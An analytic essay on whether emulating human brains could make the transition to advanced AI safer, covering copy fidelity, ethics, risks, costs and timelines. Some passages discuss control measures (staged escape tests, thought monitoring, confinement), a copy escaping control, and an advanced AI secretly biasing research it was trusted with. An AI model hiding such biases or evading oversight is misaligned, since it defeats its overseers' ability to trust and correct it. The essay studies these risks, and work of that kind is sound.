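The people choosing whom to copy would have decades of evidence about each candidate's character, which nobody has for a new kind of AI. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that psychology and psychiatry could help testers spot antisocial tendencies in an emulation. He also thinks a bad choice would do limited harm at first, because the world already had seven billion minds of human ability when he wrote and none had taken it over, and because the brain's messiness would make it hard for an emulation to improve its own intelligence quickly.

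*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, an essay on AI alignment, treats emulation as an existence proof that two minds can be very unequal in ability and still closely aligned. A fast copy of a person would be more capable than the original, but would probably still care about the original and about their shared family, friends and causes. The example addresses many people's worry that a more capable mind may not care about a less capable one.

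The weak version of this claim is that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original. The essay expresses confidence in this and predicts that even an all-powerful copy would protect the original. The strong version is that a copy could carry out almost perfectly what the original wanted before the upload. The essay describes this as roughly true of some people but not others, and suggests that even a loyal copy would drift from its original over time.

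The evidence for both versions is mostly the author's prediction of how they would behave as a copy. The claim is also narrower than the safety argument needs, since the author doesn't believe in shared "human values" and wants only to align one mind with one other. A copy of a dictator could be perfectly loyal to the dictator, but everyone else's safety would depend on how the copy treats strangers. A perfect copy would treat them only as well as the original would with the same power.

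### How life as software could change a person

A copy's habits would have formed in a life with one body, at an ordinary pace, among other people. At a thousand times human speed, it would experience years between daily conversations with human friends. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that early emulations could run at about five times human speed at most, but even then the copy would experience five days between those conversations. Operators could give a fast copy company, but only other emulations could keep up with it in conversation. No human has lived much beyond 120 years, so nobody knows what a copy would be like after a thousand years.

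Copying the same person many times also weakens the protection that institutions get from requiring several people to agree. Suppose five officials must all approve a dangerous experiment, and a bribe has a 1% chance of swaying each of them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that it sways all five is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If they are five fresh copies of one person, whatever persuades one will probably persuade the rest, so the chance could be close to 1%. Copying several different people would restore much of the protection.

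Powerful people also depend on soldiers, officials and colleagues who can refuse to cooperate. An emulation could fill those jobs with copies of itself, so it matters a great deal who is copied. Eth expects the public to prefer unusually ethical people, but he notes that in the future economy the economist Robin Hanson describes, employers copy whoever is most profitable. Hanson thinks those workers would be more law-abiding and trustworthy than most people today. But their economy would also be much more competitive, and firms might skip safeguards to save money.

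Overwork is another danger. The uploading essay suggests that a copy forced to work constantly for no reward might try to escape and take over its original's life. Even an accurate copy might do this, since many people would do the same if someone enslaved them.

The hardest case is a copy that edits its own mind. Eth expects emulations to avoid changes that would turn them into people they didn't want to be, but each edit changes the mind that judges the next one. Suppose a copy rejects any edit that would alter more than 1% of what it cares about. After 100 edits, it could still have lost about 63% of its original values (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Nobody can really measure values in percentages, but the example shows how edits that each look minor can add up. A saved version of the original could review every edit, but it might not understand what a much more intelligent successor was doing. The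 2026 memo points out that small biochemical changes already alter personality, and that making someone much smarter would be a far larger intervention.

The memo also argues that researchers can see more of what happens inside a language model than they could inside an emulation. An emulation's operators could read the voltage of every simulated neuron, but they would also need to know what those voltages meant. Researchers have built tools for interpreting artificial networks, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* suggests that these might eventually help people understand and steer detailed brain models, though it calls the idea speculative. The memo's point makes it harder to argue that emulations are clearly safer than language models, but it doesn't show that they are more dangerous. The tools for language models are imperfect, and people have much more experience judging other people than judging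 language models.

A well-chosen copy that ran near human speed, had company and rest, and never edited itself would probably be about as trustworthy in a powerful job as the original person would be. But those limits would remove much of the plan's appeal. Salamon's hope of four thousand years of working time depended on running researchers at a thousand times human speed, and there is no evidence of how people behave after experiencing centuries at that speed.

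### Testing a copy and treating it well

Many precautions that could make an emulation safer would be cruel if it is a conscious person. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, illustrate this conflict with a fictional emulation called Emma. In their story, AI causes catastrophes in the 2030s and governments ban larger models. By 2080 a company called OpenMind has turned to emulation, which the ban doesn't cover. It builds Emma from brain scans of thousands of volunteers, starting with settings averaged across the volunteers and adjusting them by trial and error.

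At first her mind is incoherent. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, she seems to be in a state like dreaming or psychosis, and after another million or so she can think clearly. The company then puts her through about ten million subjective years of testing and correction before a limited release. Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in this treatment, six of which come directly from safety measures.

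| What the company does to Emma | How it helps safety | The wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tricks her into thinking she has escaped | Reveals what she would do if nobody could stop her | Deception |
| Erases memories and deletes whole copies | Stops her forming long-term plans and removes failed versions | Destruction |
| Alters her brain when she has unwanted thoughts | Removes dangerous goals | Brainwashing |
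| Monitors her thoughts constantly | Exposes plans she is hiding | Surveillance |
| Keeps her in a secure virtual world | Limits the damage she can do | Confinement |
| Weakens her ability to seek power or improve herself | Keeps her under control | Stunting |

The other four wrongs are creating her mainly to use her, making her suffer, making her work without pay or free consent, and denying her any political voice.

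Testing a copy poses a serious problem for the third premise, that people could tell when an emulation was faithful enough. Testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure even to show that a copy's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If they restart the copy from a saved state for each trial, they either end 3,000 short lives or make one person forget 3,000 experiences, depending on what counts as the same person. Staged tests of how the copy would behave with real power also require deceiving it.

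OpenMind might reply that Emma's life is good on balance, especially if the company gives her plenty of pleasure to make up for the harm. Bradley and Saad doubt that this would happen in practice, because most people buy cheap meat even when they could pay more for meat from animals that lived well. They also cite the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's point that supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle anyone to punch her in the nose. Pleasure given to a later Emma also doesn't compensate the earlier ones the company deleted.

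The company might also say that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first. Bradley and Saad answer that if every company reasons this way, they create the race they fear.

They doubt that consent would solve the problem, because Emma can't consent to the process that forms her mind, and the company can't easily get informed consent from someone it has to deceive. This objection is weaker for a copy of a particular person. A volunteer could agree before the scan to monitoring, resets and staged emergencies, much as patients in a drug trial agree that they may receive a placebo without knowing it. The copy would remember agreeing, but it might change its mind after many resets. If the company ignored its objections and continued, it would be acting without the copy's consent.

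Prior consent helps least with damaged copies, because some may be too confused to remember or understand what the volunteer agreed to. Engineers would probably run many faulty emulations before producing a faithful one, and some might be terrified or in pain without being able to report it. Engineers could watch for activity that accompanies pain in ordinary brains, but Bradley and Saad note that a badly disordered brain may be in states that neuroscience has never studied. Switching off the circuits for pain could also damage the rest of the mind.

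Engineers could reduce the harm by doing most of their debugging on small pieces of tissue and keeping early runs very short. A thousand failed runs of one minute each would add up to less than 17 hours of experience, compared with millions of years in Emma's story. That would still be a moral harm, and validating the methods on animals first would add another. Later attempts to save money could do more harm. The 2026 memo discusses training a cheaper artificial network to imitate an emulation, and notes that producing the training data might mean running the emulated person through years of experience.

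Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay creating such beings until they have dealt with these problems, though they don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible. The same argument would apply to other AI systems that might have moral interests, but it is especially hard to dismiss for a close copy of a human brain. Kind treatment would sometimes also make a copy safer, since a copy with rest, company and a fair share of what it earned would have less reason to rebel.

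### A copy that passes for thirty seconds

An incomplete copy could be harder to recognise than a confused or suffering one. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes an emulation that behaves like the person for about 30 seconds but learns by non-human rules.

Suppose engineers have scanned a woman's brain and know how her neurons respond from moment to moment, but not how experience changes her synapses. They invent a learning rule and adjust its settings until the emulation can remember a list of words and learn a new card game as quickly as she could. In a half-minute conversation, the rule has almost no time to change anything, so the emulation has her memories, humour and opinions.

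Then a colleague lies to the copy to win a promotion. The woman herself would have been angry, trusted the colleague less and perhaps forgiven him eventually. The artificial rule strengthens whatever leads to success, so the copy might mainly learn that lying works. After a year of this, the artificial rule has produced many of the copy's newest habits and may have weakened older ones that got in the way of success.

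Testers could run 3,000 separate half-minute trials, 25 hours in all, without seeing any of this. The problem is also worse than ordinary drift from slightly wrong update rules, which has no particular direction, because a rule trained to improve performance could steadily push the copy towards whatever improves it.

### Filling the gaps with machine learning

The case against emulation research argues more broadly from this example that a project weakens its safety case whenever it uses machine learning to replace something it couldn't copy.

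1. The reason to expect human values in an emulation is that its mechanisms came from a human brain.
2. When engineers train a missing part by how well the whole emulation performs, they find a mechanism that works. Many mechanisms would work, and most of them aren't the human one.
3. It is much easier to reward an emulation for being useful than for being good or human. Even if engineers train it to imitate people, it may get the behaviour roughly right by a different method.
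4. Each trained part therefore makes the emulation more capable without adding much reason to trust it.

The simulated fish and the crab's stomach rhythm described earlier support the second step. In each case, a model with incorrect internal settings could match familiar behaviour but go wrong when conditions changed.

The main reply is that engineers can restrict what training can find by fixing the wiring and the equations for each type of neuron, and using machine learning only to estimate missing numbers from recordings of real cells. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* makes the related argument that only a small share of the systems that could behave intelligently would be safe for people, and that data about brain activity, wiring and bodies might narrow the possibilities towards that share. It calls this a premise that still needs careful examination.

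The simulated fish also supports this reply, because the search came much closer to the real circuit when it used an outline of the wiring. However, that circuit was far simpler than a brain.

Recordings from a real brain would leave some settings undetermined. If a model neuron has ten settings and the recordings fix seven combinations of them, three combinations remain free. Training the whole emulation to perform better can change those three in whatever way helps, without worsening the neuron's match to the recordings. The restricted method then has the same problem as the unrestricted one. It would be safer to set the free combinations to typical human values and never adjust them for performance, even if the emulation worked less well as a result.

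Whether machine learning weakens the safety case depends on what engineers use it for. Using it to estimate how quickly cells in the visual system respond, based on recordings of similar cells, would do little to make a copy less humane, but using it to invent the rules by which the copy learns from reward, punishment and other people could make it much less so. Researchers have the fewest measurements of lasting learning, so engineers in a hurry would be most tempted to fill in those rules by training the copy to perform well.

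Researchers could test the restricted method on a mouse. They would fit the model to a calm animal and freeze the fitted numbers and learning rules. Then they would frighten the real mouse and the simulated one in the same way, and check whether both became equally wary over the following days. Success would be good evidence for the method in mice, though human conscience might still depend on something the experiment didn't test.

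*NeuroAI for AI Safety* also suggests that a detailed brain model might at least fail in human-like ways. That would help, because people know how to recognise someone who is drunk, depressed or paranoid. The faults of a copy with artificial learning rules might not resemble any human condition, so people might not recognise them.

### Partial emulations as ingredients for AI

A flawed copy is dangerous to the people who run it. The fifth premise concerns a wider danger, that research towards emulation could help somebody else build unsafe AI before anyone makes a faithful emulation.

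The case against emulation research starts from the fact that some parts of a brain are much harder to model than others. Researchers will probably have good models of a single neuron or a patch of cortex long before they can copy a person. Suppose they work out how a patch of mouse cortex learns. An AI company could build a version with many more neurons, connect it to ordinary machine-learning software and train it to make money. The company wouldn't care whether the system had a mouse's character or a human's, so it could stop once the system was useful, years before the emulation project finished.

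The author doesn't think a project could avoid this by keeping its results secret, because emulation would take many people many years. Copying a brain without understanding it wouldn't avoid it either, since tools that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of one. The project could leave out the rules for lasting learning, which may be the most valuable part for AI companies, but then the emulation couldn't do long research projects. The author concludes that solving between about 5% and 95% of the problem would do harm, and that most projects would end up in that range.

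The conclusion depends on how much harm partial results do. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a project has a 10% chance of full success, worth 100 points, and a 90% chance of stalling, which does 20 points of harm. Its expected value is 10 − 18, or −8. If stalling does only 5 points of harm, the expected value is 10 − 4.5, or +5.5, so the project becomes worthwhile even though its chance of success is the same.

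Eth shares the worry about incomplete copies but reaches a different conclusion. He compares AI designed from scratch, AI loosely inspired by the brain, and emulations of particular people. Following Bostrom, he considers loosely brain-inspired AI the least safe, because it would be messier than a system designed from scratch, and so harder to align, and would lack the compassion that comes with a whole person. He therefore draws safety as a J-shaped curve that dips as AI becomes more like the brain, then rises to its highest point at full emulation. He based the curve on this reasoning, not data.

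Eth still favours reaching emulation first, as long as the attempt doesn't make loosely brain-inspired AI more likely to arrive before it. Someone would probably later build more powerful AI from scratch, but he thinks fast, carefully chosen emulations would handle that transition better than biological people could. He recommends developing tiny probes to measure activity inside living neurons and synapses because, he argues, emulation would need such details, while a loose imitation could rely on general principles. But the probes would also help researchers discover those principles, and Eth acknowledges that they would speed up brain-inspired AI relative to AI designed from scratch.

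*NeuroAI for AI Safety* is more cautious about copying whole brains. It favours research that improves safety without greatly increasing what AI can do, and recommends copying selected human strengths, such as reliable perception and cooperation, while leaving out known human failings. It compares emulation to building an aeroplane with feathers, which may not be the most efficient way to fly. It also expresses the hope that brain simulations will speed up the exchange of ideas between neuroscience and AI, which critics of emulation research fear, and predicts that this will benefit safety.

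### Byrnes's reply about human drives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023) that at least one part of this research helps safety more than it helps AI companies. "X-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.

Byrnes distinguishes the parts of the brain that run large learning algorithms, such as the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, from the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain hundreds of specialised circuits. These include the circuits behind hunger and, he thinks, the social instincts that make people care about one another. He wants researchers to understand these specialised circuits first, because otherwise someone could build a machine that learns like a cortex before anyone knows how to give it anything like compassion.

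A wiring map would help much more with those specialised circuits than with the learning algorithms. In the cortex, the strengths and connections of synapses mostly record what an animal has already learned, like the weights of a trained language model, and reveal the learning procedure only indirectly. Scientists have also studied the cortex for decades, so Byrnes thinks another map would add little. But they have neglected many circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, where the wiring itself is an important clue to what each circuit does.

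This is a good reason to separate brain mapping from the rest of emulation research. It doesn't justify emulation as a whole, because an emulation that can learn also needs the cortex's learning rules. Byrnes himself doubts that emulation will come first. He expects that once scientists know enough about the brain to emulate it, they will also know enough to build other brain-like AI, and that somebody will probably do that sooner. A finished human wiring map might at least keep the gap between the two small.

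His reply also depends partly on what kind of AI people build. In 2023 he expected language models to level off before they could transform the world, which made brain-like AI the main concern. The Future of Life Institute episode *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025) still discussed brain-inspired methods as perhaps the most plausible route to AGI. But language models have kept improving quickly. A map of the circuits behind compassion might still help people train them, but nobody has shown how to turn those circuits into a training method for a system with no hypothalamus.

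### How much AI companies still have to gain

AI has reached its present abilities with little help from detailed brain data. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) credits neuroscience with inspiring an important design for computer vision, and compares a central part of language models to human attention. But it reports that fewer new ideas have come from neuroscience in recent years, as companies have relied on more computing power and data. AI increasingly influences neuroscience, and Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect it to drive much of the further progress in brain mapping.

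The 2026 memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring powerful AI forward by only about a day on average. If the effect grew in proportion, $10 billion would bring it forward by about three months. The estimate is rough, and an average can hide a small chance of one very important discovery. Some researchers think such a discovery is likely. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) predicts that the field's next set of ideas will most probably come from work combining neuroscience and AI. Flourish, a company that reportedly has $500 million in funding, is also cited in the case against emulation research. One neuroscientist there hopes to find the brain's "core algorithm".

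AI's progress also creates a dilemma for supporters of emulation. If an emulated researcher could do important work that AI can't, her brain must think or learn in some way that AI doesn't, and AI companies might learn how to do the same from a partial emulation. If AI can already do the work, those companies would gain little from a partial emulation, but the only reason to want the emulated researcher would be that people trusted her more than AI. A strategy based on trust alone largely avoids the worry that emulation would advance AI capabilities, but it depends even more on the copy being faithful.

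The argument against partial emulations is therefore weaker than it would have been before language models. It still applies where brains may have an advantage, especially in learning from a few examples. It would also matter more under a ban on larger AI models, like the one in Emma's story. Such a ban would give emulation researchers more time, but their discoveries about learning could help companies build more powerful AI without exceeding the size limit.

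## Whether emulation could arrive in time to matter

An emulation-first strategy requires a trustworthy copy of a person's brain to exist before AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous without one. The published forecasts put human emulation decades away, and most describe emulating a generic human brain rather than a particular person's.

### What the dates refer to

Schons thinks researchers could build a well-validated emulation of a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish within three to eight years. If they succeed, he expects the first convincing mouse model in the 2030s and the first human one by the late 2040s. He calls these estimates optimistic and very uncertain.

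| Target | Date | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fly or larval fish | 2029–2034 | about $100 million |
| Mouse | 2030s, or up to ten years later | $1 billion, or up to ten times as much |
| Typical human brain | late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | tens of billions of dollars, or up to ten times as much |
| Particular person, with memories and character | no date given | no estimate |

Schons thinks the first models will be generic because modellers will have to pool data from many brains to get enough. It is also unclear whether these models would learn. Schons lists lasting change in the wiring among his minimum requirements, so his dates should be for emulations that can learn, but the 2026 memo on emulation and AI treats them as dates for a frozen-weights emulation. The computing estimates by Zanichelli and colleagues leave out lasting learning.

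*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* reports a survey of 22 people who work on preserving brains. On average, they gave a 62% chance that emulation will ever be able to revive people preserved in 2025 or earlier, and most expected it to arrive before other methods of revival. But "ever" could mean centuries from now, and people in that field are likely to be more hopeful than other scientists.

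### Scanning a human brain

The 2026 memo has the most complete estimates of what emulating a person would take. Its calculations relied heavily on the AI model Claude, so the estimates are worth checking against the sources.

Tracing every neuron requires images that divide the brain into cubes about 10 nanometres wide, and a human brain contains about 1.2 × 10²¹ of these. Zanichelli and colleagues put the working speed of the fastest electron microscopes, which scan with 91 beams at once, at 100 to 200 million cubes a second. At the higher speed, one microscope would need

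1.2 × 10²¹ / (2 × 10⁸ per second × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds per year) ≈ 190,000 years.

The memo puts the cost at around $100 billion, which is also Schons's estimate for a first human connectome at current prices. He therefore assumes that scanning will get much cheaper when he budgets tens of billions for a whole emulation. The $100 billion figure may be too low. Zanichelli and colleagues report that these microscopes can cost $1,000 to $5,000 an hour, and even at $1,000 an hour the scan would cost about $1.7 trillion.

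Expansion microscopy could be much cheaper. In one demonstration, a standard microscope took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. At that rate, a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. A newer kind of light microscope collects data 56 times as fast, so about 16,000 of them could image a human brain in a year. Buying that many would cost up to $4 billion. However, this microscope can't yet resolve enough detail to trace every neuron, so the estimate holds only if engineers can combine its speed with the slower method's resolution.

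The cost also depends on how many proteins the scan has to label. Technicians can label four to six in each round of imaging, so 20 proteins would take about four rounds, or 64,000 microscope-years. Schons warns that modellers might need hundreds of labels. At five per round, 200 labels would take 640,000 microscope-years, and finishing the scan in one year would require $160 billion worth of microscopes.

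The memo's estimate of laboratory work is less reliable. It calculates that a one-millimetre block of tissue would be 16 centimetres across after expanding 16-fold. The correct figure is 1.6 centimetres, so the memo overstates the volume of gel a thousandfold. It may also understate the labour. It assumes that 1,000 to 2,000 people could process the brain in a year as blocks one millimetre thick, but the sections Zanichelli and colleagues describe are typically 0.05 to 0.07 millimetres thick. Cutting the brain that thinly would produce 14 to 20 times as many layers to handle.

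### Correcting the map

Experts took over 3.5 hours per neuron to correct the software's tracing in the mapped piece of human cortex. At that speed, correcting the tracing of all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people.

AI is already reducing the work of proofreading. PATHFINDER, a tracing system that Google researchers described in 2025, reportedly made proofreading 84 times as fast on high-quality images. Proofreading a human brain would still take about 1.8 million person-years, so the process would have to become roughly another thousand times faster for a staff of 2,000 to finish in a year. Given how quickly AI has improved at recognising images, that seems achievable well before the 2040s.

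Another approach is to give each neuron its own combination of proteins, like a barcode, so that software can match pieces of the same cell even where it can't trace the cell between them. Researchers usually deliver the genes for these proteins with viruses while the animal is alive. One of the better viruses reaches only 5–20% of brain cells, and a human volunteer would have to accept the treatment before the scan.

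### Finding the rules for learning

The update rules would have to come from separate experiments, such as the memo's proposal to stimulate and preserve neurons grown in dishes. Each measurement would cost $30 to $100 by the memo's rough estimate. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, more than the cheaper kind of scan.

Nobody knows which number is closer. If the brain has 1,000 types of neuron, a million measurements would give 1,000 per type, and those would have to cover many combinations of past activity, chemical state and time since the stimulus. Neurons in a dish may also learn differently from neurons in a brain. The update rules are therefore the hardest part of the schedule to estimate, and very few people are working on them.

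### Running one copy

Estimates of the computing power needed depend even more on the level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues note that those in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report run from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second. Zanichelli's group uses as a reference point a model that updates every part 10,000 times a second. Each neuron in the model has five compartments, and the synapses have short-term changes but no lasting learning.

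| Part | Operations per second for each | Number in a human brain | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 3.45 million | 86 billion | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| Synapse | 80,000 | 170 trillion | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |

The memo took the figures for each part from the project's data repository. Schons, who led the project, separately gives a total of about 10¹⁹ operations per second, so this estimate seems sound. An H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 67 trillion operations of the right kind each second, so a real-time emulation would need about 209,000 of them even if they never had to wait for data.

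The memo gets from there to 10,000–40,000 chips in three steps.

1. Most synapses are idle at any moment, so the computer updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. If neurons fire once a second on average, this cuts the work for each synapse from 80,000 operations a second to about 100. The neurons then account for nearly all the remaining work, and a few thousand chips could do it.
2. The chips still have to hold the state of every synapse in memory, including the extra information needed for learning. Stored compactly, this comes to about 3.5 million gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the emulation needs about 40,000 chips.
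3. Deleting the weakest synapses saves memory. Depending on how many the modellers delete, the total falls to between 10,000 and 20,000 chips.

The third step is risky for a faithful copy. Many weak synapses have almost no effect at a given moment, but learning might later have strengthened some of them. Nobody has tested the shortcut in a detailed brain model. Using newer chips is a safer way to reduce the hardware needed. The largest that Zanichelli and colleagues mention holds 288 gigabytes, so about 12,000 of them could store every synapse.

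The first step also makes the total computing depend much more on how detailed the neurons are. Before it, neurons account for only 2% of the work, so giving them ten times as many compartments would add only about a fifth to the total. After it, the same change would multiply the total nearly tenfold, to about 23,000 H100s. With 500 compartments per neuron, a copy would need about 230,000 H100s. The simplified neurons with a few branches discussed earlier would therefore save a great deal of money if they proved accurate enough.

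At $2 per chip per hour, the memo's estimate comes to $20,000–80,000 for each hour that a copy runs. The central figure of $40,000 is 200 times the hourly cost the memo assumes for a senior professional. Running the copy at five times human speed would reduce the cost to $8,000 per hour of thought, but it probably couldn't run much faster. Each step of the model simulates 100 microseconds, so at five times human speed it has to finish within 20 microseconds. Updating the neurons takes about 11 microseconds, and the chips need the rest to exchange spikes. At ten times human speed, each step would have to finish within 10 microseconds, which is too short even for updating the neurons.

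Salamon's plan relied on emulated researchers who could think a thousand times faster than people. No one has shown how to run an emulation at that speed on any planned hardware, though simpler neuron models or specialised chips would help.

### AI in December 2026

AI systems already do some of the work that supporters of emulation wanted copies to do. For example, Aygün and colleagues built a system that wrote programs to predict a fish's brain activity. The programs did better than researchers' own models, except over the shortest interval. The 2026 memo forecasts that AI will match people across most intellectual work within 20 years, and probably within five to ten.

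These systems also cost far less to run. The memo estimates that the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Employers would have no economic reason to choose the emulation, so its value would depend on people trusting it more than they trusted AI.

Schons's optimistic date for emulating a generic human brain is more than 20 years away, and AI development would have to slow down enormously for an emulated person to arrive first. The strategy might still work if AI sped up the research or governments held AI back.

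### If AI does the research

The memo supposes that very capable AI arrives tomorrow and that about $10 billion is available for equipment. It assumes this AI would solve tracing, software and experimental design almost at once. Three slow physical stages would remain.

| Stage | Time | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the update rules | 3–12 months | Each batch of neurons takes one to three months to mature |
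| Scanning and checking a mouse | 2–4 months | Each failure means preparing and scanning another brain |
| Scanning a person | 2–4 months | Fixing, swelling and staining the tissue takes weeks, however many microscopes there are |

Each stage depends on the one before it, so together they take 7 to 20 months. The memo concludes that emulation would arrive a year or more after such AI. It also warns against skipping the mouse, because a human scan that missed an important molecule would destroy the volunteer's brain without producing a working copy.

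Even this is probably too optimistic for a copy that people could trust, because the schedule includes little time to check whether an emulated person's character drifts. To detect a small drift that the emulations share, about 15 emulated people would have to live for ten simulated years each. At five times human speed, the test would take two years of real time, and at $40,000 an hour per copy, it would cost about $10.5 billion. Adding it brings the delay to between two and a half and four years, provided the first version passes.

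According to the memo, AI progress is unlikely to stall just when AI becomes able to build emulations, so the first trusted copies would probably arrive among much more capable AI systems.

The plan is also somewhat circular. People wanted emulations partly because they didn't trust advanced AI, but advanced AI would design the experiments, infer the rules for learning and correct the map. An AI with bad aims could hide a bias in those rules that no human could find. If its makers had good reason to trust it with this work, they would have less need for an emulation. Less capable AI tools would be safer, since researchers could check their results on mice, but would save less time.

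Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process dramatically, because it consists of dozens of interdependent steps, many involving living or preserved tissue. If a third of the 22 years until 2048 goes on physical work that AI can't speed up, the process would still take about seven years even if AI did everything else instantly. The one-third is a made-up figure, and robots and more equipment could shorten the physical work, but faster thinking alone won't bring the date forward to the next year or two.

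### If AI development pauses

A pause in AI development would have to last more than 20 years for emulation to catch up without AI's help, even if Schons's optimistic date proved right, and about 70 years at the far end of his error bars. If an international agreement had a 10% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 73% chance of surviving for three years but only about a 10% chance of surviving for 22 (0.9²² ≈ 0.10). The more plausible plan is therefore a short pause that starts once AI can speed up emulation but before anyone builds something much more powerful. Governments would have to stop companies from improving AI systems while letting an emulation project use the best ones. They would also have to prevent anyone from using the project's discoveries about the brain to break the pause.

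### The case for funding it anyway

The memo estimates how much a donor could reduce existential risk by spending $100 million on emulation now. It considers only a world with a pause, since it sees no use for emulations in a race. The money would make emulation arrive about nine days earlier after advanced AI exists, and the memo gives this a 0.3% chance of getting the copies finished before the pause collapses. It puts the chance that emulations are useful and that politics allows such a pause at 10% × 10%, or 1%. In that world, it assumes, having the copies in time would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The product is

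0.003 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.000003,

or three chances in a million.

The memo concludes that this is probably not a good use of money compared with other ways of reducing the same risk. It is not obviously bad by ordinary standards. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, a three-in-a-million chance of preventing it would save 24,000 lives in expectation, at about $4,200 each. But nearly every number is a guess, and raising both of the 10% chances to 30% would make the expected benefit nine times as large. The calculation also ignores any harm from partial emulations, which could easily outweigh such a small benefit.

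By the memo's figures, small projects would buy more time per dollar than large ones. It estimates that the first $10 million would buy half as much time as $100 million, and that $1 billion would buy less than twice as much as $100 million. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so a large project would run out of trained people to hire.

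The best thing to fund is probably Schons's $100 million programme on flies and fish, extended to test whether a model keeps what an individual animal has learned. It would show which biological details matter before anyone spent billions on a human scan. A failure would be useful too, because AI safety planners could then stop counting on emulation. Success would help neuroscience and the testing of new drugs even if emulation never made AI safer.

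Some uses of emulation don't require it to arrive before advanced AI. If people come through the transition to advanced AI safely, they may want emulated people to join a long period of thinking about what humanity should do next, and they may want to revive people whose brains are in storage. A later society with trustworthy AI could do the research for both far more cheaply than anyone can now, so there is little reason to hurry it.

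Preserving brains is more urgent than emulating them, since people who die without preservation can't be scanned later. Practitioners in the biostasis survey named poor preservation, even under ideal conditions, as one of the most likely reasons that today's methods would fail. Someone who mainly wants emulation for its uses after the transition might therefore do better to fund preservation research than emulation research.
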